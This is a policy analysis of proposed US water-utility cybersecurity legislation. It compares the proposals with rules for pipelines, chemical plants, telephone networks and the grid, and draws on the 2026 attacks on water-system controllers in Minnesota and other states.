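Ampyx Cyber's comparison of the bills, *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026), describes the new organization as made up largely of the companies it would regulate. The bill requires the organization to be independent of utilities and to choose its directors in a balanced way. But the organization's members must include people who have owned or run water systems, and the experts available to write the standards would mostly come from the industry, as they do at NERC.

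S. 5368 would revive much of the 2023 memorandum with clear authority from Congress. EPA would set baseline standards through public rulemaking, which deals with the procedural objection. Inspectors would then check a utility's operational technology, and any office network connected to it, against those standards. They would also read the cybersecurity parts of its assessment and emergency plan and could reject them. Utilities now certify documents that nobody reads. The bill would end that practice, but only for the utilities inspected in a given year.

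The bill also addresses some of the earlier complaints about secrecy and expertise. It would exempt the documents from federal and state public records laws. A state could take over enforcement only if it showed that it had enough qualified staff, and EPA would handle enforcement elsewhere. *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, says the bill would also make state and locally owned systems subject to the coming federal duty to report cyber incidents, from which the 2022 reporting law exempted them. Local governments supply water to most Americans, so that exemption would leave a large gap in any national incident count.

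The section of S. 5368 that orders the baseline standards sets no deadline for them, although EPA would have two years to develop separate measures of the sector's progress. The bill also doesn't say how large the yearly inspection sample must be. If inspectors visited 500 of the country's 153,000 public water systems each year, an average system could expect a visit about once every 300 years. Inspectors would choose systems partly by risk, so they would visit large or poorly protected ones more often, but they might never visit most small ones.

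### Where Congress, the associations and the states stand

Neither bill has become law as of December 2026. At the end of August, Ampyx Cyber found that H.R. 2594 had three cosponsors, no hearing and no companion bill in the Senate. Schiff's office had said he might try to add S. 5368 to a larger package before the end of the year.

Shelley Moore Capito, the West Virginia Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for S. 5368, called the summer's attacks "frightening" but said the solution was more resources. In *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026), she said utilities lack the capacity to defend themselves and can't tell what help to request because they have never faced such a threat. Willson writes that lawmakers' reluctance to burden the smallest systems has blocked minimum standards for most of two decades.

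Funding has gone further than regulation. In July 2026 Capito's committee unanimously approved a water infrastructure bill that would open several EPA programs to cybersecurity projects for the first time. WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026) reports that one of those programs would receive $25 million a year. In the House, Rep. Cisneros introduced a bill to renew an EPA grant program for small and disadvantaged systems (Rep. Cisneros's office, *Rep. Cisneros Introduces Legislation to Reauthorize Water Resilience and Cybersecurity Funding*, 2026).

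Much of the industry now says it wants binding rules, provided the sector writes them. AWWA (2025) supported H.R. 2594 when Crawford introduced it. After the July attacks, AWWA (2026) urged Congress to pass the bill and to provide more money for rural systems. The National Association of Water Companies, which represents private utilities, also supports the bill. Private companies have already invested in their defenses, according to the association, so uniform standards may cost them less than they would cost a small town.

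In November 2026, NARUC, the national association of state officials who regulate utility prices, passed a resolution on water cybersecurity at its annual meeting. NAWC, which represents private water companies, says the resolution matches the framework it has long supported, which includes a sector-led organization with enforceable standards. Because NAWC advocates for that framework, it may have stressed the parts of the resolution it liked. State commissions usually regulate private water companies and have little authority over city-owned systems, so their support doesn't show that the local governments that supply most Americans would accept the same rules.

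### The objection that money should come first

Many people who represent small utilities say that Congress should pay for security before requiring it. A system serving 1,000 people might have two or three employees, who also read meters and repair mains. If a rule required $50,000 a year of security work, it would cost $50 per resident, compared with five cents in a city of a million. AWWA estimates that drinking water systems will also have to spend $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion over the next 25 years, much of it on replacing old infrastructure.

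Schiff's office says his bill is not an unfunded mandate because it would authorize $300 million for each of two state-run funds. Split equally among the nearly 49,500 community water systems, the money for the drinking water fund would come to about $6,000 each. That could pay to replace an exposed modem, but not for a specialist. The funds mainly offer low-cost loans, which towns have to repay, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

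The 2018 law had a similar weakness. It authorized grants of $25 million a year for 2020 and 2021, about $2,500 for each system it covered. It barred utilities from spending the grants on staff, monitoring or maintenance, so a small utility could have used one to buy a security system but not to pay someone to monitor it.

The objection is much stronger against rules like the grid's, which require constant record-keeping and trained staff, than against a short list of basic measures. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the hackers in the 2026 attacks had exploited the lack of "basic cybersecurity controls we've known about for, honestly, decades." Changing a factory password costs almost nothing. Taking a controller off the public internet is often cheap too, although a utility that relies on remote access may have to buy a safer connection or send someone to the pumping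 station.

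## Pipelines, chemical plants and telephone networks: sectors whose rules changed

Comparing the grid with the water sector also means comparing large companies with small towns. Sectors whose rules changed avoid this problem, because the same companies operated both with and without binding rules. Pipelines moved from voluntary guidance to binding orders in 2021. Federal security inspections of chemical plants ended in 2023, when the law authorizing them expired. Telephone companies had a new federal security duty for ten months in 2025 before the regulator withdrew it. Economists have also studied the chemical industry's voluntary program, Responsible Care, by comparing members with non-members.

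### Voluntary guidelines for pipelines

A 2007 law required TSA to issue pipeline security regulations if it thought them appropriate. TSA instead issued voluntary guidelines in 2011 and revised them in March 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the agency did not track whether companies adopted them.

TSA also reviewed the headquarters and individual sites of companies that consented, but the agency had very few staff to do this. GAO reported in December 2018 that the pipeline branch had the equivalent of 14 full-time staff in 2012 and 2013, and one in 2014. In 2019 GAO told Congress that the branch had six from 2015 to 2018. With more than 3,000 operators, that was more than 500 companies per employee.

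TSA's site inspections also covered only the facilities that operators themselves had identified as critical, and operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had identified none. That was at least 38% of the 90 systems for which TSA had a count. Some of the criteria for critical facilities were vague. One operator told GAO that "mass casualties" could mean a fixed number of victims or enough to overwhelm the local health department. Another wrote its own criteria and found two more critical facilities. Three of the ten operators GAO interviewed said some companies might be taking advantage of the vagueness.

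TSA officials replied that these companies had enough spare capacity to do without any single site, and that staff had questioned the companies closely. Electric utilities had used similar reasoning to leave plants and substations off their early lists of critical assets.

TSA also followed up on its own advice inconsistently. In 2010 GAO recommended that TSA track whether companies acted on its reviewers' recommendations, and in 2012 GAO accepted that TSA was doing so. But by 2018 TSA had not tracked the recommendations from its corporate reviews for five years.

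All ten operators said they had adopted the parts of the guidelines that applied to them, although one skipped the recommended vulnerability assessment every 36 months because it lacked staff. Five called the guidelines generally or somewhat effective, one was neutral, and four gave no view. The Natural Gas Council, a group of trade associations, argued that flexible guidelines let companies stay ahead of new threats, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls for reforms in TSA's pipeline security program* (2018). But GAO had not chosen the ten operators at random, and each company decided for itself which guidelines applied. Nobody in government knew how secure the pipelines were, so there is no baseline for measuring the effect of the rules that followed.

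### The Colonial Pipeline attack

Colonial Pipeline's 5,500-mile system carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to the eastern states. On May 7, 2021, the company found that the criminal group DarkSide had encrypted files on its office network, including those on billing computers, and was demanding a ransom. The hackers had logged in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, and had copied almost 100 gigabytes of data.

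The hackers are not known to have reached the computers that run the pumps and valves. Colonial itself shut down the pipeline because it feared the ransomware would spread to those computers. It paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and began restarting the line on May 12. By then panic buying had emptied gas stations across the Southeast.

Before the attack, TSA had urged Colonial to take part in its voluntary security reviews but could not require it to. A review might have found the old account, or might have missed one forgotten login among thousands. The attack showed that securing only operational technology would not be enough, since a break-in to the office network had stopped the flow of fuel.

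### From fixed deadlines to company plans

TSA issued its first binding pipeline directive later that month. Critical operators had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and assess their weaknesses. TSA announced a second directive, which required specific protections, in *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements for critical pipeline owners and operators* (2021). According to the Federal Register, that directive also required each company to have an outside party review its network design every year.

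TSA has a legal power to issue such directives without public comment when transportation security needs immediate action. EPA had no comparable power behind its 2023 memorandum on water inspections. The drawback for TSA was that operators had no formal chance to point out impractical requirements in advance. They complained afterward, and TSA rewrote the July 2021 directive a year later:

| Subject | July 2021 | July 2022 |
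|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All office and control systems, for measures such as password resets | Those whose compromise could disrupt operations |
| Passwords | Reset on office systems by August 25, 2021, and on control equipment by November 23 | The company's own schedule, with documented safeguards for exceptions |
| Software patches | Install all within 30 days | Install by risk, starting with flaws that attackers are known to use |
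| Malicious software | Weekly scans | Policies for continuous monitoring and detection |

The patch deadline shows why operators objected. Suppose a security patch requires restarting the computer that controls a compressor station, and restarting it stops the gas. Under the 2021 text, the company had to install the patch within 30 days anyway. Under the 2022 text, it could wait for planned maintenance if it protected the computer in another way, such as by cutting its connection to the office network. The grid's rules allow similar flexibility on patches, though they set how often companies must check for new ones.

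TSA (2022) described the new version as "performance-based." Dempsey (2022), in *Cybersecurity Regulation*, argues that the label is wrong because a performance-based rule needs a result that someone can measure. His example is the federal rule on child-resistant medicine caps, which doesn't specify a design but requires that at least 85% of a test group of 200 young children fail to open the package within five minutes. A comparable rule for pipelines would have to state what share of attackers a network must keep out, and nobody knows how to test that.

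Dempsey calls the 2022 directive "management-based" instead, because it requires companies to adopt policies and procedures. An inspector can check that a company has a patching strategy, but the directive doesn't measure how much safer the strategy makes the pipeline. He doesn't think this makes it a bad rule. He recommends mixing approaches and thinks some precise technical requirements are worth keeping, such as locking an account after several failed logins.

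Under the narrower coverage, an office system counts as critical if its loss could interrupt operations, so Colonial's billing computers might well have qualified. But companies make the first judgment about which systems qualify, as they did with critical facilities before 2021. TSA now has to approve their plans, however, and can reject one that leaves too much out.

TSA kept revising the directive after that. Its July 2023 version added duties on testing, reporting and documentation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023). TSA renewed it with further changes in *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024). The version that took effect in May 2025 still requires companies to divide their networks, control access and monitor continuously, as Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025)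 shows.

In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent replacement for its emergency pipeline orders, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*. The Congressional Research Service counts 293 operators that the rule would cover, including 115 pipeline operators, and puts the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years. That averages about $730,000 a year for each operator, though bus companies would pay much less because they would only have to report incidents. TSA had not finalized the rule by June 2026, five years after the Colonial Pipeline attack, so the pipeline rules still rested on emergency orders that TSA has to keep renewing. The Congressional Research Service warned that the administration's drive to cut regulation could delay or narrow the permanent rule.

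### What the pipeline record can show

There is little public information on compliance. TSA has not published violation totals like NERC's, or a count of the operators that passed inspection. In September 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security urged TSA to track and follow up more closely on how operators were carrying out the 2021 directives. GAO had made almost the same criticism of the voluntary program. Binding rules let TSA require information from operators, but it still needed staff to review what they submitted.

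Even good inspection data would not show how much the directives improved security. Colonial's shutdown gave every pipeline executive a reason to spend more on security even without an order from TSA, and insurers and boards were asking questions too. The directives came within weeks of the attack, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of the attack itself. Incident reports don't help either, because the directives also made reporting compulsory.

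A better test would compare pipeline operators just important enough for TSA to designate as critical with operators that fell just short of designation. Both groups knew about the Colonial attack, but only the designated operators had to follow the directives. Researchers would need security data on both groups, but TSA collects plans only from the operators it regulates.

### Chemical plants after the inspections stopped

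The federal program for high-risk chemical sites, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began in 2007. Its main aim was to stop terrorists from stealing chemicals that can make explosives or from releasing toxic ones. The Department of Homeland Security sorted the sites into four tiers by risk. The standards set goals and let each site choose its methods. According to GAO, each site had to write a security plan, which the department reviewed, and inspectors then checked that the site was following it. The standards included cybersecurity, but much of the work concerned fences, guards and inventory.

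CISA ran the program, which covered about 3,200 sites by 2023. The agency said it did about 160 inspections a month and found at least one security gap in more than a third of them. It also checked thousands of names a month against the government's terrorist watch list, so that sites would know who was getting access to dangerous chemicals.

The program's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House had passed an extension by a large majority, but the Senate did not act in time, and Congress had still not renewed the program two years later. CISA lost the power to inspect sites, enforce their security plans or check names against the watch list, though it continued to offer voluntary help.

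The earlier inspection rate gives an idea of what the government stopped seeing:

160 inspections × 12 months = 1,920 inspections a year

More than a third of 1,920 inspections a year, or at least 640, would have found a gap. This estimate of undiscovered gaps doesn't show that security got worse. Some companies would have found and fixed the same problems themselves, while others may have neglected their plans once inspections stopped.

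Little is known about which response was more common, because the inspections that were the main source of information on the sites' security ended along with the duties. If a plant stopped testing its alarms in 2024, no federal record would show it. Serious attacks on chemical plants are too rare for a few years without one to prove much.

The lapse is also a poor test of what happens without rules. Fences and cameras that companies installed before 2023 stayed in place, and a company that expected Congress to revive the program had reason to keep its plan up to date. Some sites also remained under other security rules, such as those for ports. Any decline in security would probably be gradual and show first in training and maintenance, which outsiders can't easily see.

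### Telephone networks and Salt Typhoon

In the fall of 2024, news reports revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into American telephone companies. By the end of December the White House had counted nine companies among its victims. The hackers collected records of who called whom and when, mostly for people in the Washington area, and listened to some calls of senior political figures. They also reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

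US officials blamed basic security weaknesses. In one case, they said, a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers. Anyone who stole that login could have moved through much of the carrier's network.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, had no general cybersecurity rule for them. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, it issued a ruling based on a 1994 wiretapping law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. The law requires carriers to ensure that interceptions on their premises happen only with lawful authorization. The FCC concluded that this gave carriers a duty to secure their networks against unlawful access. The ruling took effect immediately. The commission also proposed requiring carriers to write security plans and certify each year that they had done so.

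A new majority reversed the ruling by two votes to one on November 20, 2025, and withdrew the proposal. It said the earlier commission had misread the 1994 law and that the ruling was too vague to help. It preferred to work with carriers, which had agreed to patch equipment faster, review who had access to their systems and share more information about threats. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected that nobody could enforce such promises.

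The majority had a point that the ruling was vague. It didn't specify any security measures or provide for inspections, and the yearly certification never got past the proposal stage. Like EPA's memorandum on water inspections, the ruling rested on a new reading of an old law, which made it easy to attack. But withdrawing it left carriers with voluntary commitments similar to the arrangements in place when the intrusions happened.

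This case shows almost nothing about how well binding rules work. Ten months is too short for a large carrier to rebuild its network, and the FCC never set up the checks that would have shown whether anyone had tried. The intrusions also began well before the ruling, so any that investigators found in 2025 may have started in earlier years. The case does show how quickly a regulator can withdraw a duty that rests only on its own reading of a law.

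### Responsible Care: members compared with non-members

The best evidence on voluntary programs comes from the chemical industry's pollution record, because researchers could compare companies that joined a program with companies that did not. The industry's main trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

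King and Lenox tested whether the program had reduced pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using federally required reports of toxic releases. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities.

Adding up pounds of pollution would have treated arsenic like rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They used the amount of each chemical that a company can spill before it has to notify the government. The threshold is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for the mildest:

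weighted emissions = pounds released ÷ reporting threshold

Ten pounds of a chemical with a one-pound threshold count for 10, while 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol count for 1. King and Lenox then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members in their main comparison. When they compared each firm with its own earlier record, to allow for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The program attracted companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. King and Lenox suggest that some joined for protection, because membership made poor performers look like everyone else.

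The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported large reductions. Only the comparison with non-members showed that Responsible Care probably wasn't the cause. But King and Lenox acknowledge that non-members may have improved partly because the program drew public attention to them. In that case the comparison would understate the program's benefit.

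In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticize the method of comparing firms with their own records, which gave imprecise results because few companies joined or left during the period. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. The two economists therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to a particular plant. For example, strict rules at a company's New Jersey plant might make membership cheaper for the whole company without directly changing emissions at its Louisiana plant.

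One analysis found no reduction in pollution per unit of plant size, and in several versions of it members' toxic air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than that of similar non-members. A later analysis with more plants put the increase in total toxic pollution at 15.9%. The estimates vary too much to settle the size of any harm, but both methods suggest there was no benefit.

The program may have worked better against accidents than against routine emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates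 favor the program. One possible reason for a stronger effect on accidents is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors. A voluntary code may work better when companies already have a strong interest in following it.

Companies also had a shared reputation to protect. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry formed the program. That helps explain why companies supported it even if it did little to reduce pollution.

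### Outside certification

King and Lenox thought that a program like Responsible Care needed penalties imposed by outsiders who knew what companies were doing. They contrasted it with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which had twice shared its assessments with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In 2005 Responsible Care adopted part of their advice and required members to be certified by outside auditors.

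Certification appears to have made little difference to emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared how emissions changed after 2005 at member plants and at other plants, and found no statistically detectable effect. An early draft (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) had reported a reduction, so the result depended on the analysis. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

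These results don't rule out a small benefit from outside checks. The codes King and Lenox studied also set no emission levels, so an auditor could certify a company whose pollution had not fallen. NERC's auditors check procedures too, but the companies they audit can be fined.

Of the cases here, Responsible Care comes closest to isolating the effect of a program, since members and non-members faced the same laws and the same market in the same years. But the comparison is between a voluntary program and no program, so it can't show what binding rules would have achieved. Toxic emissions are also much easier to count than security weaknesses. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists nearly 1,200 facilities under outside audit and a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for non-members over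 the same years, a reader can't tell how much of that fall the program caused.

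## What attackers have done to water systems and power grids

In late July 2026, hackers locked staff out of controllers at water utilities in about a dozen US states. Some systems lost pressure or flooded, and a water authority near Atlanta told some customers to boil their water. In NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial security firm Dragos, says he can't recall an attack that disrupted so many targets at once. No similar attack on the US grid is publicly known. Hackers have broken into small American power companies, but gunmen have cut off electricity to far more customers than hackers have.

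### The warnings before the July attacks

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. On April 7 the FBI, CISA and other agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were disrupting programmable logic controllers across the United States. They updated the warning on July 22, four days before the Minnesota attacks. The updated version, FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), dates the disruptions to March or earlier and lists victims in local government, water and energy.

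The hackers used rented servers abroad and the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to controllers that their owners had left open to the internet. They copied each device's project file, which holds the program that controls when it starts a pump or closes a valve. Then they changed or deleted parts of the program and altered the readings on operators' screens.

Some of the changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. At one site the hackers loaded a program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. On a water tank, for example, such a change could leave the pump running after the tank was full while the screen showed a normal level.

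The agencies told utilities to take controllers off the public internet and protect any remote access with a firewall and a secure login. They also advised owners of Rockwell Automation devices to turn the physical switch on the front to "run," which blocks remote changes to the program. In a press release that day, EPA (2026) said that improvements like these often involve changes in procedure, not expensive equipment. Utilities had almost 16 weeks to act on the April warning before the July attacks, but no federal rule required water systems to do so.

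### Minnesota, July 26 and 27

Hackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota over two days, according to The Hacker News (2026). Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, had the most visible trouble. Its treatment plant stopped early on Monday, July 27, and the city asked residents to use less water. At about 9:30 a.m. the city said the plant was offline "for an unknown reason," according to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). A few hours later the city blamed a cyberattack.

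The town's mayor, Nate George, said in a statement that workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, while residents used water from the water tower. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) also describes the attack on Plymouth, where hackers took several control devices offline. Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, so staff ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automated controls but kept the water flowing. Maple Plain declared a local emergency on July 27 and ended it two days later.

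Braham is well below the 2018 water law's 3,300-person threshold, so federal law did not require it to assess its risks or write an emergency plan. It may have assessed them anyway, since WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that the city is now reviewing its vulnerability assessment. Its backup and water tower limited the damage more than any assessment or plan would have.

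Plymouth has about 80,000 residents, so the law applied there. The city's water system had to certify its risk assessment by the end of 2025 and its emergency plan by June 30, 2026, less than four weeks before the attack. Neither requirement would have forced the city to disconnect a controller from the internet. An emergency plan may have helped staff switch to manual operation, but the smaller towns also managed to switch.

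### From seven states to twelve

On July 30 the FBI and EPA warned that utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks since July 27. According to the agencies' *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the hackers targeted two older Rockwell controller models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. They changed each controller's network address and set a new password. The operator's software, still using the old address, couldn't reach the controller, and an engineer who found the device couldn't log in to fix it.

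The same attack had very different effects depending on what the controller did. If it only reported a tank's level, the utility lost a reading and could send someone to look, but if it ran the pump, the pump might stop or keep going. Victims reported lost pressure and flooding to the FBI. Lost pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, which is why utilities issue boil-water notices after a pump failure.

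CISA (2026) told utilities the same day that the hackers were targeting water systems of all sizes. Many controllers were connected through cellular modems that a vendor or contractor had installed, and the utility sometimes had no record of them. Routine scans can miss these modems, as the inspector general's 2024 scan probably did. The FBI and EPA also noticed that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. If one contractor installs the same modem with the same settings in 20 towns, a hacker who gets into one knows how to get into the others.

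On August 1, Michigan reported attacks on nine water systems, all of which were still operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). A South Dakota utility also reported an incident. In Georgia, one of the Clayton County Water Authority's pump stations failed during the night, and pressure fell in the north of the county. The authority restored service within hours and lifted its boil-water advisory after testing. Clayton County has almost 300,000 residents, so the victims were not limited to small towns.

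By August 4, ABC News had counted at least 12 affected states, and The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states* repeats that figure. *Iran-Linked Hackers Target More US Water Infrastructure in New Jersey and Alabama* (Paganini, 2026) adds two names to the public list of victims. The New Jersey cases were the Cape May sewer department and the water department of Woodbine, a borough of about 2,000 people. New Jersey's cybersecurity rules for water suppliers would not cover a sewer department, and Woodbine may be close to the rules' cutoff of 500 connections.

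In August five federal agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts to break into Siemens controllers at water, manufacturing and energy sites, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. The April attackers had needed to know how each manufacturer's software worked. A ready-made script would reduce the skill required, though the controllers still had to be reachable from the internet.

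### Why the published counts differ

| Published figure | What it counts | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 | Minnesota water systems targeted on July 26 and 27 | State officials |
| At least 7 | States where utilities reported incidents to the FBI, July 27 to 30 | FBI and EPA |
| 9 | Michigan water systems attacked, all still operating | State official |
| At least 12 | States with reported attacks, partly from unnamed sources | News organizations |
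| 100 | Municipalities affected | CSIS |
| Over 100 | Internet-exposed systems that hackers targeted during all of July | CISA |

These figures use different units. Suppose hackers reach five pumping stations in one city, each with a controller on its own modem. The stations could count as five exposed systems in CISA's figure, but they involve only one utility, one municipality and one state. CISA published its figure on August 21, and Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes it as "over 100 internet-exposed systems." SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls them utilities in its headline, but CISA did not say how many utilities owned the systems.

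CISA's count also covers the whole month, so it may include attacks from before July 26. It counts systems that were targeted, some of which may have kept working. The CSIS figure of 100 municipalities comes from a commentary, *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, that doesn't explain how it got that number.

The count could have risen from seven states to twelve without the attacks spreading. Some utilities may have noticed the attacks late, or told their state before they told the FBI. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* relied on people familiar with the matter, who could have known about cases that states had not announced.

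The public can't tell how many utilities lost service. Minnesota law keeps individual cyberattack reports secret, according to Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide*, so the known effects are mainly those in the four cities that chose to describe them. Those cities may have had the worst problems, or they may just have been more open. The state found no ransom demand.

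### Who carried out the attacks

US agencies have formally attributed the attacks they described in April to an Iranian-affiliated group. Their July 30 alert about that month's attacks on water systems names no country, and as of December 2026 the US government does not appear to have formally attributed those attacks. The most recent accounts, from late August, still describe the link to Iran as unofficial.

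Much of the available evidence suggests that Iran was responsible. Intelligence agencies assessed that it was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, though officials told reporters that the assessment was not definitive. WaterISAC reportedly told its members that the attacks were "aligned" with earlier Iranian campaigns, according to SecurityWeek's *Water Sector Cyberattacks Reportedly Hit at Least 12 States*. Joe Slowik, a threat researcher at the data company Dataminr, attributed them to the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iranian hackers had already attacked American water controllers in 2023, and the war gave them a reason to attack again.

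But the two campaigns differed in their targets and methods. The April advisory, as updated in July, lists newer Rockwell models along with Schneider and Siemens devices, while the July 30 alert names only the two MicroLogix models. Some of the hackers in the earlier campaign made hidden changes that could go unnoticed for weeks. The July hackers mostly locked operators out, which everyone noticed within hours. One group could have used both methods, but another country or a copycat could also have learned from the published warnings. Lee raised this possibility in SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*, saying it was "probably Iran" but "probably isn't enough in geopolitics."

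It is unclear whether anyone claimed responsibility. NPR reported on August 12 that neither Iran's government nor its best-known hacking groups had done so. CSIS says that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Revolutionary Guards, claimed the attacks as a warning and as retaliation, possibly after NPR's story. The claim would be weak evidence of who was responsible, because CSIS also says that Iranian groups exaggerate what they have done.

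President Trump blamed "grossly incompetent" officials in Minnesota, while Governor Tim Walz blamed Iran and accused Trump of knowing that Iran was responsible, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). A utility would have needed the same defenses against this attack whoever carried it out.

### Whether the campaign reached the bulk grid

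The April advisory names energy alongside water and local government. When it first came out, Utility Dive noted that it didn't say which sectors had suffered disruptions. The July update says that energy organizations were among those using the disrupted controllers, but it doesn't name them, and "energy" includes oil and gas companies as well as electric utilities.

Some known victims are outside the water sector. In March, hackers broke into the control systems of an oilfield wastewater site in Utah. CSIS lists fuel tanks at gas stations among the targets since February. Lee told NPR that he knew of victims of the July attacks in other sectors, but he didn't say which. None of these accounts identifies a registered entity.

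So it is unknown whether the campaign disrupted any registered entity. A serious attack on a large control center would be hard to hide, but a company could keep quiet about a locked controller at a small power plant. NERC sent the April warning to electric companies and asked them to report suspicious activity more readily than usual. Those reports go to NERC's information-sharing center and to the government, which don't publish them individually. The lack of a publicly known grid victim is therefore weaker evidence of no disruption than silence from 30 water utilities would be, since a town whose taps run dry has to explain why.

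### What the CIP standards would have required

The hackers relied on a few missing protections. The controllers were reachable from the internet, many had a weak password or none, and some had no firewall between the modem and the outside world. On the grid, the duty to fix these weaknesses depends on the impact rating of the site:

| Missing protection | Medium-impact site | Low-impact site | Local distribution |
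|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall between the controller and the internet | Required, with a reason for every permitted connection | Only necessary connections allowed | No CIP duty |
| Changed default password | Required | Not required | No CIP duty |
| Secure remote login | Separate gateway and multifactor login | Controls on vendors' access; checks on other remote users to follow | No CIP duty |
| Backup for restoring the device | Required | Not required | No CIP duty |

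A controller like the ones in Minnesota would have violated several requirements at a medium-impact substation. The owner would have had to list the device, put it behind a controlled boundary, change its password and check it for security patches every 35 days. An auditor could have asked for proof of each step. The owner would also have had to keep the information needed to restore the device, which is what Braham used to recover.

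Even this would not rule out a forgotten modem. FERC's auditors have found companies whose contractors neglected their firewalls, and an audit may miss a device that is not on the list. A rule makes such a device a violation and gives the company a reason to look for it, but does not ensure that anyone finds it.

Braham has 1,700 people, so the closest electrical equivalent to its pump is a switch on the lines that serve a few thousand homes, not a large substation. The CIP standards usually don't cover such switches. A small power plant with a low impact rating would have had to limit outside connections, but it could have kept its factory password. Copying the grid's rules along with its exemptions would therefore have changed little for most of the water systems the hackers reached.

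### Earlier attacks on water systems

In November 2023, soon after EPA withdrew its inspection memorandum, CyberAv3ngers broke into a pumping station run by the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The station used a controller from Unitronics, an Israeli company, and the hackers put an anti-Israel message on its screen. They chose the station more for its equipment than for its location. The same campaign compromised at least 75 Unitronics devices in the United States, many of which still had the default password or no password.

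Two months later, in January 2024, a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflowed for more than half an hour after hackers got into the software that controlled it. Workers shut off remote access and ran the system by hand. A pro-Russian group posted a video of the intrusion, and the security firm Mandiant linked the group to Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit. The group also claimed to have manipulated a French hydroelectric station (Tech Newsday, *Russian-linked hackers target U.S. and European water systems*), but the French newspaper Le Monde found that it had broken into a small mill instead.

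The best-known American water hack, reported in February 2021 at the treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, may not have been a hack. An operator said that someone had taken over his computer remotely and raised the setting for lye from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Water plants add small amounts of lye to control acidity, but large amounts are dangerous. The operator reversed the change at once, and the county sheriff announced a cyberattack three days later.

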